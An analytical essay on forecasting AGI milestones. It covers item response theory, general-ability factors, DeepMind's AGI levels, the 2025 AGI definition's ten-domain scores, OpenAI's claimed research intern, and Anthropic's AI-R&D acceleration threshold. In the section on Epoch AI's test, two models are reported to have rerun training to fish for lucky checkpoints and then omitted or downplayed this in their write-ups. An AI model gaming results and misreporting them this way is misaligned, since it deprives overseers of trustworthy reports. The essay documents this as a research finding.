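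The formula also shows how often to expect out-of-order results from a correctly ordered list. Suppose two tasks have difficulties of 0 and 1, a model has an ability of 0.5, and *a* equals 1. The model has a 62% chance of passing the easier task and a 38% chance of passing the harder one. If the results are independent, it will pass only the harder task about 14% of the time (0.38 × 0.38). One pair out of order is therefore weak evidence against a list's order.

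METR's time-horizon formula has the same form. It uses the logarithm of the time a task takes a person as the difficulty, and the logarithm of the model's time horizon as the ability. Item response theory estimates the difficulties from the AI results alone, so it does not need human times. Researchers make a table of which models passed which tasks, then find the abilities and difficulties that best fit it. Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the result, so the scale has no natural zero or unit.

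In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a similar formula for whole benchmarks. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Forecasters can follow this trend even after models reach the top score on any single benchmark, but it assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues say is not strictly true.

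### Whether tasks that are hard for people are hard for AI

Child development and job seniority are useful guides to the order of AI milestones only if the same things are difficult for people and AI. Moravec's paradox is the best-known reason to doubt this, but difficulty can also differ between people and AI on tasks that need no body.

The strongest evidence of agreement between difficulty for AI and difficulty for people comes from software. Liu and colleagues estimated task difficulty from AI results and compared it with human completion times for 170 of METR's tasks. The logarithm of human time rose linearly with difficulty for AI, and the linear fit accounted for 81% of the variation. With each extra unit of difficulty, tasks took people about 2.3 times as long.

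On exam questions, the agreement between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI nearly disappears. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used the answers of thousands of language models to estimate the difficulty of questions in six sets. It compared these estimates with signs of difficulty for people, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were close to zero, and some were negative. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for AI at 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. *RIDE* (2025) found a moderate correlation, about −0.52, between human ratings of the difficulty of mathematics problems and the models' accuracy. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 0.42 with human time, a much weaker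 link than Liu and colleagues found.

Part of the explanation is probably that METR's tasks range from a few seconds of human work to many hours. Over that range, almost any measure of size will separate easy tasks from hard ones. Exam questions differ much less, and question length and school grade are poor measures of how many people would fail them. This explanation fits Fithian's analysis of METR's data, in which tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes.

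Range can't explain the results of *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of 108 long tasks on a computer desktop, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts. Of the tasks that would take a skilled person more than two hours, 76% were hard for AI agents. But of those that would take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. Some of these short tasks needed quick reactions, and the agents, which were leading models as of June 2026, worked from occasional screenshots. In one booking task, an advertisement that a person would close without thinking drifted across the screen, and by the time an agent clicked on the close button, the button had moved.

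So a list-maker can be fairly confident that AI will be able to do a ten-minute software project before it can do a month-long one. Human difficulty is a much poorer guide to the order of two tasks of similar length, or of tasks that depend on different abilities.

### One general ability or several

AI models could all complete a list of tasks in the same order if they differed only in one general ability. But if they differ in several, a model that is strong in code and weak in vision will complete the tasks in a different order from one with the opposite strengths.

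Researchers test this with a method that the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced for human intelligence in 1904. They check whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, then calculate how much of the variation a single underlying number, the general factor, can explain. For people, it is usually 40 to 60%. The figures for AI tend to be higher:

- A 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) summarises, put it at 66%.
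- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks.
- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks.
- Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found about half, using benchmarks from 2023 or later.

These figures partly reflect the passage of time. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a sample that mixes old and new models will show high correlations even between barely related abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* adds that studies disagree about the number of factors because the models keep changing and the benchmarks cover too few kinds of task.

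The largest analysis found that one factor is not enough. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 openly available models and six benchmarks. They preferred one in which the chance of a correct answer depends on

a₀g + aₖsₖ − b,

where *g* is general ability, *sₖ* is a separate ability specific to benchmark *k*, and the two weights *a* differ from question to question. The general factor was strong and rose reliably with the size of the model. The specific abilities behaved differently. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, raised the ability specific to the instruction-following benchmark but tended to go with a lower one on a benchmark of reasoning about stories.

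The general factor may have weakened as developers specialise. Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when models trained to reason at length appeared. But the later group had only four models, and the best models were already close to full marks on some of the tests, which would weaken the correlations anyway.

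Epoch AI found a weak second factor, which it named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. These models were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. This matched Anthropic's priorities at the time, so the order in which models reach milestones may depend partly on what their developer chooses to work on.

A general factor can also arise for two reasons with very different implications for forecasts. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, a single ability underlies all the tasks, and developers who improve it improve everything. Reaching one milestone is then good evidence that others will follow, even on tasks nobody has trained for. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want all of them. A milestone that no company is paying for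 could then stay out of reach while other scores rise. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, though Epoch AI took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an unusual task that developers have not trained for also follow the general factor, but it is hard to know what is unusual for a model whose training data is secret.

### Tasks that no model has passed

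Item response theory can estimate a task's difficulty once some models have passed it and others have failed. While every model still fails, it can't distinguish a fairly hard task from an almost impossible one. Suppose the best model has an ability of 0 and the discrimination parameter *a* is 1. The model would have about one chance in a thousand of passing a task with a difficulty of 7, and practically no chance at a difficulty of 50. Ten failures in a row would be almost equally likely on either task.

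Liu and colleagues therefore left out the tasks in one cybersecurity benchmark that no model had solved. Ho and colleagues kept the newest benchmarks but warned that their method probably overestimates how hard these are, because few models have done well on them. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) notes that exam designers can rely on a large and fairly stable population of students, whereas the population of AI systems is small and always changing, so a task's difficulty may change too often to be useful.

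## Levels and capability profiles: Google DeepMind and the 2025 definition of AGI

A checklist records separate achievements, but someone still has to decide how many of them add up to general intelligence. Researchers have tried to settle this in advance, either by giving a whole system one level or by scoring it separately on several abilities.

### Levels of AGI

Before proposing their levels, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared nine definitions of AGI, from the Turing test to the claim that the chatbots of 2023 already qualified. They decided to judge what a system can do, regardless of how it does it or whether anyone has put it to use. Physical tasks are optional, but a general system must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help. The levels apply separately to narrow and general systems:

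| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | People doing small online jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Early rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
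| 4: Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means people who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues don't always follow this rule. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but professional illustrators would be much harder to beat.

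The order of the levels is certain, because a system at the 90th percentile has also passed the 50th. (The order of OpenAI's five levels is not guaranteed, because each describes a different kind of system.) The time between levels can vary widely. Computers took 37 years to go from novice to champion at chess, while publicly available general-purpose models took about a year to go from below a bronze medal to a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad. Morris and colleagues expect progress between levels to be uneven, and suggest that a system that can learn new skills may reach the next level faster.

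A separate scale describes how much people let the AI do. It runs from no AI, through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to fully autonomous agent. People can choose a low level of autonomy for a very capable system. A driving instructor, for example, may want a car that doesn't drive itself. Morris and colleagues estimated how capable AI would have to be for each level to become practical, and expected full autonomy only with Virtuoso AGI or better. Full autonomy came earlier for some work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists an OpenAI project in which AI autonomously found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs. This is consistent with the 2023 paper, which allows for a general system strong enough in one field to work alone there.

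### What level is GPT-6 Astra?

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that it is at least Competent at learning small, unfamiliar games. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already settled an open problem in mathematics, which suggests that Astra is a Virtuoso or better in that subject. But in early 2026, Todd argued in *Do we already have AGI?* that AI was superhuman at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost everyone at others. Continual learning is still a weakness.

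To give Astra an overall level, a judge has to know what counts as "most" cognitive tasks. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 tasks and reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 70 of them and the 90th percentile on 55. If "most" means more than half, the model is an Expert AGI (level 3). If it means at least 90%, the model falls short of Competent and is only Emerging (level 1), the level ChatGPT had in 2023.

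Morris and colleagues declined to set a percentage. They thought it would be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. By that standard, Astra is probably still Emerging. They also wrote that a judge can show a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Taken literally, this is much stricter than "most tasks", because a few failures would disqualify a system from a level.

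The choice of tasks matters as much as the percentage. Astra would do better on a test with 20 kinds of mathematics and one kind of memory than on a test with the opposite balance. Morris and colleagues proposed a "living benchmark" to which people would keep adding tasks, but left its contents to a wider group of researchers. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that the researchers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the framework's treatment of scope, because it classes every system as either narrow or general, and proposed five levels of generality instead.

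### Ten scores instead of one level

Because general models perform better at some tasks than others, Morris and colleagues recommended that developers publish the mix of levels behind a model's overall rating. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on such a mix. Its 33 authors include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the critic Gary Marcus. The paper defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's, and divides these abilities into ten domains.

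The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed it by giving people many different tests and grouping abilities whose scores tended to rise and fall together. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who also co-wrote the AGI definition. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the ones that need a body, such as smell, touch and movement.

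Each domain is worth ten points:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
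| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Choose the flat shape that folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
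| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Within each domain, the points go to narrower abilities. GPT-5's 7 for reasoning consists of full marks for deduction (2), understanding other people's beliefs (2) and planning (1), half marks for induction (2 out of 4) and nothing for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback. The total is then a plain average of the ten domains, each as a percentage:

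(90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 10 = 57%.

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. The choice of weights greatly affects the score. If the definition counted storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, as McGrew's list does, GPT-5 would score 61%. If memory storage carried 40% of the weight and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 38%.

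### Why 57% is not 57% of the way in time

A score of 57% doesn't give a date for AGI by itself, because the estimated rate of progress depends on the starting point. Someone who counted from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, would conclude that AGI was 52 years away. But GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, and at that rate the remaining 43 points would take until early 2029.

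That line combines points of very different kinds. Ten of the 30 new points came from handling images and sound, which GPT-4 as tested couldn't do at all, and developers can add those abilities only once. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed had not improved. These three domains account for 23 of the 43 missing points, and for any of them, a straight line through its scores would never reach full marks.

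A better forecast considers each gap separately. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) did this in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, shortly after the definition, which Adam Khoja co-wrote, came out. They asked whether closing each gap would take ordinary research and engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, or a change as large as the design that underlies modern language models. They thought ordinary work would close every gap except memory storage, which needed a breakthrough on the scale of the reasoning models.

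The evidence was good for some gaps and weak for others. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's models went from 43.8% in May 2024 to 70.8% in August 2025, compared with an average of 88.9% for people. GPT-5 still gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions in a test of factual recall, but Anthropic's models gave them much less often, so a rate that high was clearly avoidable. The best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott's optimism there was based on a general expectation that improvements elsewhere would help.

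Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to the Substack edition of Khoja and Hiscott's essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in these dates.

Nobody appears to have published a full score for any of those newer models. Hendrycks and colleagues' website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, uses the figures from the original table. Some gaps have probably closed. The definition places ARC-AGI puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, and Khoja and Hiscott noted in 2025 that models scored below human level on them. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored close to full marks on ARC-AGI-2.

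However, full marks for reasoning would raise GPT-5's total by only three points, to 60%. The open problems AI has solved in mathematics would add nothing, because GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics. The scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so a forecaster who watched only the total would miss most of the past year's progress in these fields.

### When one ability is missing

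An average also hides failures. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves point out that a system could score 90% overall but zero on memory storage, and that the resulting kind of amnesia would severely limit its usefulness. They compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest part, and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects to plain averaging. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because it scores zero for memory storage. If it earned one of the ten points there, its geometric mean would rise to 49%, while its plain average would rise from 57% to 58%. Neither change would be a good measure of how useful the model had become. Khoja's threshold of 95% avoids the worst of the problem, since a system that loses fewer than five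 points in total must have more than half the marks in every domain.

Another objection is that the ten domains may be the wrong ones for AI. CHC theory describes how abilities vary among people, who all have similar brains. AI models can combine abilities in ways that people don't, and the combinations change as developers change their methods. Krakauer, for instance, found a weaker general factor among newer models. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers should check whether human intelligence tests measure the same things in computers before relying on those tests.

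Hendrycks and colleagues answer that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They also argue that testing models on human categories of ability exposes workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". A model with no lasting memory can keep a whole project in its working memory, but they consider this too expensive and inefficient for work that lasts weeks. A model that recalls facts unreliably can search for them, but in their view search is no substitute for remembering private experience. Whether they are right is an empirical question. If a system with a file of notes can do a job for a year as well as a person who remembers it, the missing human ability matters little for forecasting.

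### Google DeepMind's 2026 framework

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed their own capability profile. They objected that earlier measures, including the 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, did not cover all of human cognition and lacked solid comparisons with people. The 2025 definition also lets anyone grade a system by hand, so two graders may disagree about the same model.

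The new framework has eight basic faculties:

- Perception: taking in and interpreting images, sound and text.
- Generation: producing text, speech, movements and computer actions.
- Attention: focusing on what matters and ignoring the rest.
- Learning: gaining knowledge and skills from experience or instruction.
- Memory: storing information and retrieving it later.
- Reasoning: drawing valid conclusions.
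- Metacognition: knowing and controlling one's own thinking.
- Executive functions: planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking.

Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, depend on several of the others. Mathematics, which made up a tenth of the 2025 score, is no longer a separate category, and speed is now to be measured across all ten faculties.

The protocol has three stages. Researchers first give the AI a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the AI can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent group should check both the tasks and the results. Researchers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of those adults the AI outperforms on each faculty. The paper doesn't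 combine the ten percentages into a total, so a high result on one faculty can't offset a low result on another.

In the 2023 framework, a Competent system had to match the median *skilled* adult, so a medical system had to match the median doctor. The new framework takes the 50th percentile among adults in general, most of whom know little medicine, so a forecaster can't treat the two medians as the same milestone.

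Reaching the median in all ten faculties is still harder than reaching it in one. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do it. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, about one person in 11 would. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly acknowledge that 100% on their own scale describes somebody who has mastered every area they test, not a typical graduate.

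Burnell and colleagues also treat tools differently. They would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers increasingly sell models and tools as one product and often don't disclose how the parts work. They recognise that a system with internet access could pass a history test by searching, in which case the test would no longer measure memory. To address this, they would give the human participants the same tools.

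The paper shows profiles for three imaginary systems but none for a real one. It reports that there are too few good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and Google DeepMind has turned to outside researchers for more, partly through a contest on the data-science platform Kaggle. This work does not seem to have produced a complete profile of a current model.

### The objection that AGI is not a milestone

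All these schemes assume that it matters when AI reaches human level. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a good milestone for the Manhattan Project because the explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI.

They argue that a technology changes the economy only as people adopt it. Companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise work, which took decades with electricity and computing. They also distinguish capability, which belongs to the AI, from power, which depends on what people let it do. For example, an AI might know enough to replace a medical researcher, but it couldn't do the whole job unless society let it run experiments on patients. Laboratory tests therefore can't settle whether AI outperforms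 people at most jobs, because that depends partly on conditions outside the AI.

Both groups of researchers accept some of this. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that make human labour obsolete. Morris and colleagues use several levels instead of a single endpoint, and they rate a system's potential instead of its deployment because laws and social attitudes can delay the deployment of a capable system. But they suggest that Competent AGI may bring rapid social change, a view that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

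Genewein and colleagues, who include Shane Legg, agree that reaching AGI may not bring a single dramatic change, but they expect a series of large changes. They estimate that even if AI gained no new abilities, better chips and more efficient software would cut the computing cost of running today's systems at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion now would cost under $1,000 in ten years. On this view, AI could transform the economy without crossing any particular threshold.

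Leading AI companies earned nearly twice as much in 2025 as AI Digest's forecasters had predicted. This suggests that customers are adopting AI faster than expected, but revenue doesn't show how far they have reorganised their work. Narayanan and Kapoor also make an exception for AI that improves itself. They doubt that it will cause unlimited acceleration, but they admit that they could be wrong and want early warning of it. They point out that it could arrive before or after AGI.

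Their objection is strongest against treating a date for AGI as a date for mass unemployment or rapid growth. Forecasters can still predict the capability itself, provided that the pass condition is clear.

### A date for "Minimal AGI"

In November 2026, Legg, a co-author of both Google DeepMind frameworks, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" arriving before 2028 at better than even, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Minimal AGI appears to be a similar standard to his older definition of AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues place that older definition at about the Competent level.

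The level makes Legg's forecast easier to compare with others. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that the head of Google DeepMind expects AGI in two to three years. Hassabis's later date is compatible with Legg's because he wants AGI to have human-level ability across a broad range, and has proposed an "Einstein Test" that very few people could pass. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about something close to Expert AGI, and their even-odds date falls in the late 2050s. That harder standard explains some of the gap of about 30 years between their date and Legg's, but the gap probably also reflects disagreement about the speed of progress.

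There is no agreed way to decide whether Legg's forecast came true. If judges rule in January 2028 that Minimal AGI has arrived, his 65% forecast earns a good Brier score of 0.12. If they rule that it hasn't, he gets 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have got by forecasting 50%. Judges assessing the same model could reach either ruling if they disagree about what counts as "most tasks".

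A profile would also help forecasters update their estimates in the meantime. Suppose tests in mid-2027 put the best AI in the bottom tenth of people at learning. A forecaster might give that result a 20% chance if Minimal AGI were going to arrive before 2028, and a 60% chance if it were not. By Bayes' rule, Legg's 65% would then fall to 38%. The 20% and 60% are invented, and a forecaster could estimate them properly only from a series of profiles that showed how quickly earlier models had overcome their weaknesses.

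## Milestones set by the companies: OpenAI's dated goals and Anthropic's research threshold

No one has agreed on who should judge whether Legg's forecast has come true. OpenAI and Anthropic have set milestones for their own work and decide for themselves when they have reached them. Their recent milestones are about automating AI research, which matters to forecasters because it could shorten the time between all later milestones.

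### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024, OpenAI's leaders showed their staff a scale of progress towards AGI, which Bloomberg soon reported. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the five levels:

1. Chatbots: AI with conversational language.
2. Reasoners: human-level problem-solving.
3. Agents: systems that can take actions.
4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention.
5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization.

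A source told Bloomberg that OpenAI was already very close to the second level, according to The Decoder. Later that month OpenAI wrote on X that the levels were "a work in progress" and that it would share more soon, as Fanatical Futurist (2024) reports. In September 2026, OpenAI used dated goals instead of levels in its most detailed public account of its progress.

Each level is a single phrase with no test or score, so the date it was reached depends on how strictly one reads the phrase. AlphaFold was aiding scientific discovery by 2020, so on a literal reading AI had reached level 4 by then, years before OpenAI thought it was close to level 2. The order of the levels fits events better if only general-purpose models count. OpenAI's first reasoning models came out in 2024, and its researchers now use agents every day. In September 2026, OpenAI's Tejal Patwardhan said its models had helped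 solve more than 100 mathematical problems that had been open for decades (Constantin, 2026, *'We now have an AI research intern'*).

Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that it's also unclear where AGI belongs on the scale. OpenAI defines AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A system could meet that definition without being able to run an organisation, and one that does the work of a whole organisation can do more than any one person. So someone who hears that AI has reached level 4 can't tell whether AGI has already arrived or is still a level away.

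### The research intern

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced two goals in a livestream in October 2025. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, he called it "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He described these goals as the core of OpenAI's research programme.

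People outside the company had only a rough idea of what the intern would have to do. In March, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026) described a system that could autonomously run experiments, analyse data and make small discoveries. In July, OpenAI's Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days. This definition is easier to meet than the March description, in which the system worked autonomously and made discoveries. But that description was secondhand, and human interns also work under direction.

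Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. OpenAI also appears to have published its exact definition only with the result, so outsiders couldn't have used it to forecast whether the company would succeed. To its credit, OpenAI did publish figures that make the achievement look smaller.

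### Which of OpenAI's figures bear on the goal

Most of the figures in the announcement measure how much researchers use AI agents, and only a few measure how well the agents do the work.

| Figure | What it measures | Bearing on the intern definition |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August | Running time | None by itself |
| AI use worth over $600 a day for the median researcher and over $7,000 for the 90th percentile | Spending, at the prices outside customers pay | None by itself |
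| Record number of experiments per active experimenter in August | Volume of work | Weak, because OpenAI also had more computing power |
| Fewer requests to colleagues for technical help | Troubleshooting that agents have probably taken over | Some, for one kind of task |
| Rising success rates from January to July | Results on tasks that researchers assigned | Direct |
| At least one intervention in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks | How much help the agents needed | Direct |
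| High-level planning a minimal share of agents' output | The kind of work that agents do | Little, but relevant to the 2028 goal |

Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, explains that the first figure measures running time: agents ran for 24.8 hours for every eight hours of human work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misleadingly described it as more than three days of research output for every day that the human researchers work. An hour of an agent's time may be worth several hours of a person's, since agents are much faster at the tasks they can do, or it may be worth nothing, if five agents are following the same bad idea. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than humans worked, so the ratio at least tripled over the summer, but research output could have grown by far less.

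Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024, and this figure is just as hard to interpret. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic could get done, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. The estimate falls if agents write longer programs for the same job. Kwa presents this as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

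The success rates are the most relevant evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose in several groups. However, the analysis covers only tasks whose true outcome the classifier could find, and those are probably better defined than most research. Researchers also chose which tasks to delegate. If they learned to avoid what agents do badly, success rates would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. The rates would understate improvement if researchers gave agents harder work as they came to trust them.

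The interventions don't contradict OpenAI's claim, because its definition allows for human direction. But the definition doesn't limit how much, and even a weak system can finish a task with enough help. On September 29, Patwardhan said that OpenAI's models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. Fewer than half of the agents' successes were unaided, so if both figures covered the same tasks, the agents would have completed more than two-thirds of them in total. The figures may cover different tasks, though, because the intervention rate is for the preceding six months and Patwardhan may have been describing a newer model.

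Together, these figures make it plausible that OpenAI's agents can do many well-defined tasks that take up to a day, often with some help. The announcement's text gives no success rate for tasks that take a few days, although the definition explicitly includes them.

### Epoch AI's test of open-ended research

A month later, Epoch AI published a test of a harder task. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent research paper that the models had never seen. In the researchers' method, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

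Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after a similar amount of time, while Fable 5's method brought no improvement. A more generous comparison puts Sol at 35%, but it doesn't account for how much Sol's method slowed training. Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying techniques that were already available.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. Their reasoning records show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

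This doesn't contradict OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's intern does well-defined tasks under direction. Epoch AI asked the models to find an idea, test it and decide when to stop, all without help, and a human intern could easily fail at that too.

Two of the findings are still awkward for OpenAI. Newer models didn't match the paper's results, even though they had probably seen the paper in their training data and so mostly had to rebuild a known method. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial reconstruction. Rebuilding a published method is close to what a supervisor might ask of an intern, but the supervisor would also answer questions along the way. And if models exaggerate their results, somebody has to check everything they report, which takes up some of the time they save.

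The test covers only one research problem, so the exact percentages mean little. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar result from July 2026. Researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In November, Epoch AI also tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

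### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's milestone, set in its Responsible Scaling Policy, concerns the speed of progress rather than the ability of any one system. The policy sets out the safety measures Anthropic will take as its models improve. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July 2026 version. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects its overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase, as opposed to more computing power or other resources.

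In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a lot, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its main estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it found a figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's models of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's threshold.

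METR published its own estimate on November 5, after its staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

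The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index, maintained by Epoch AI, that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes models from other developers, the figure falls to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

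METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. So even if METR's estimates are exactly right, someone who requires AI to cause the full doubling would say that Anthropic has not met the threshold. Cotra thinks it has, because she requires only that AI plausibly explain the doubling. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, while the threshold is about overall progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it's unclear how far the result applies to more complex work.

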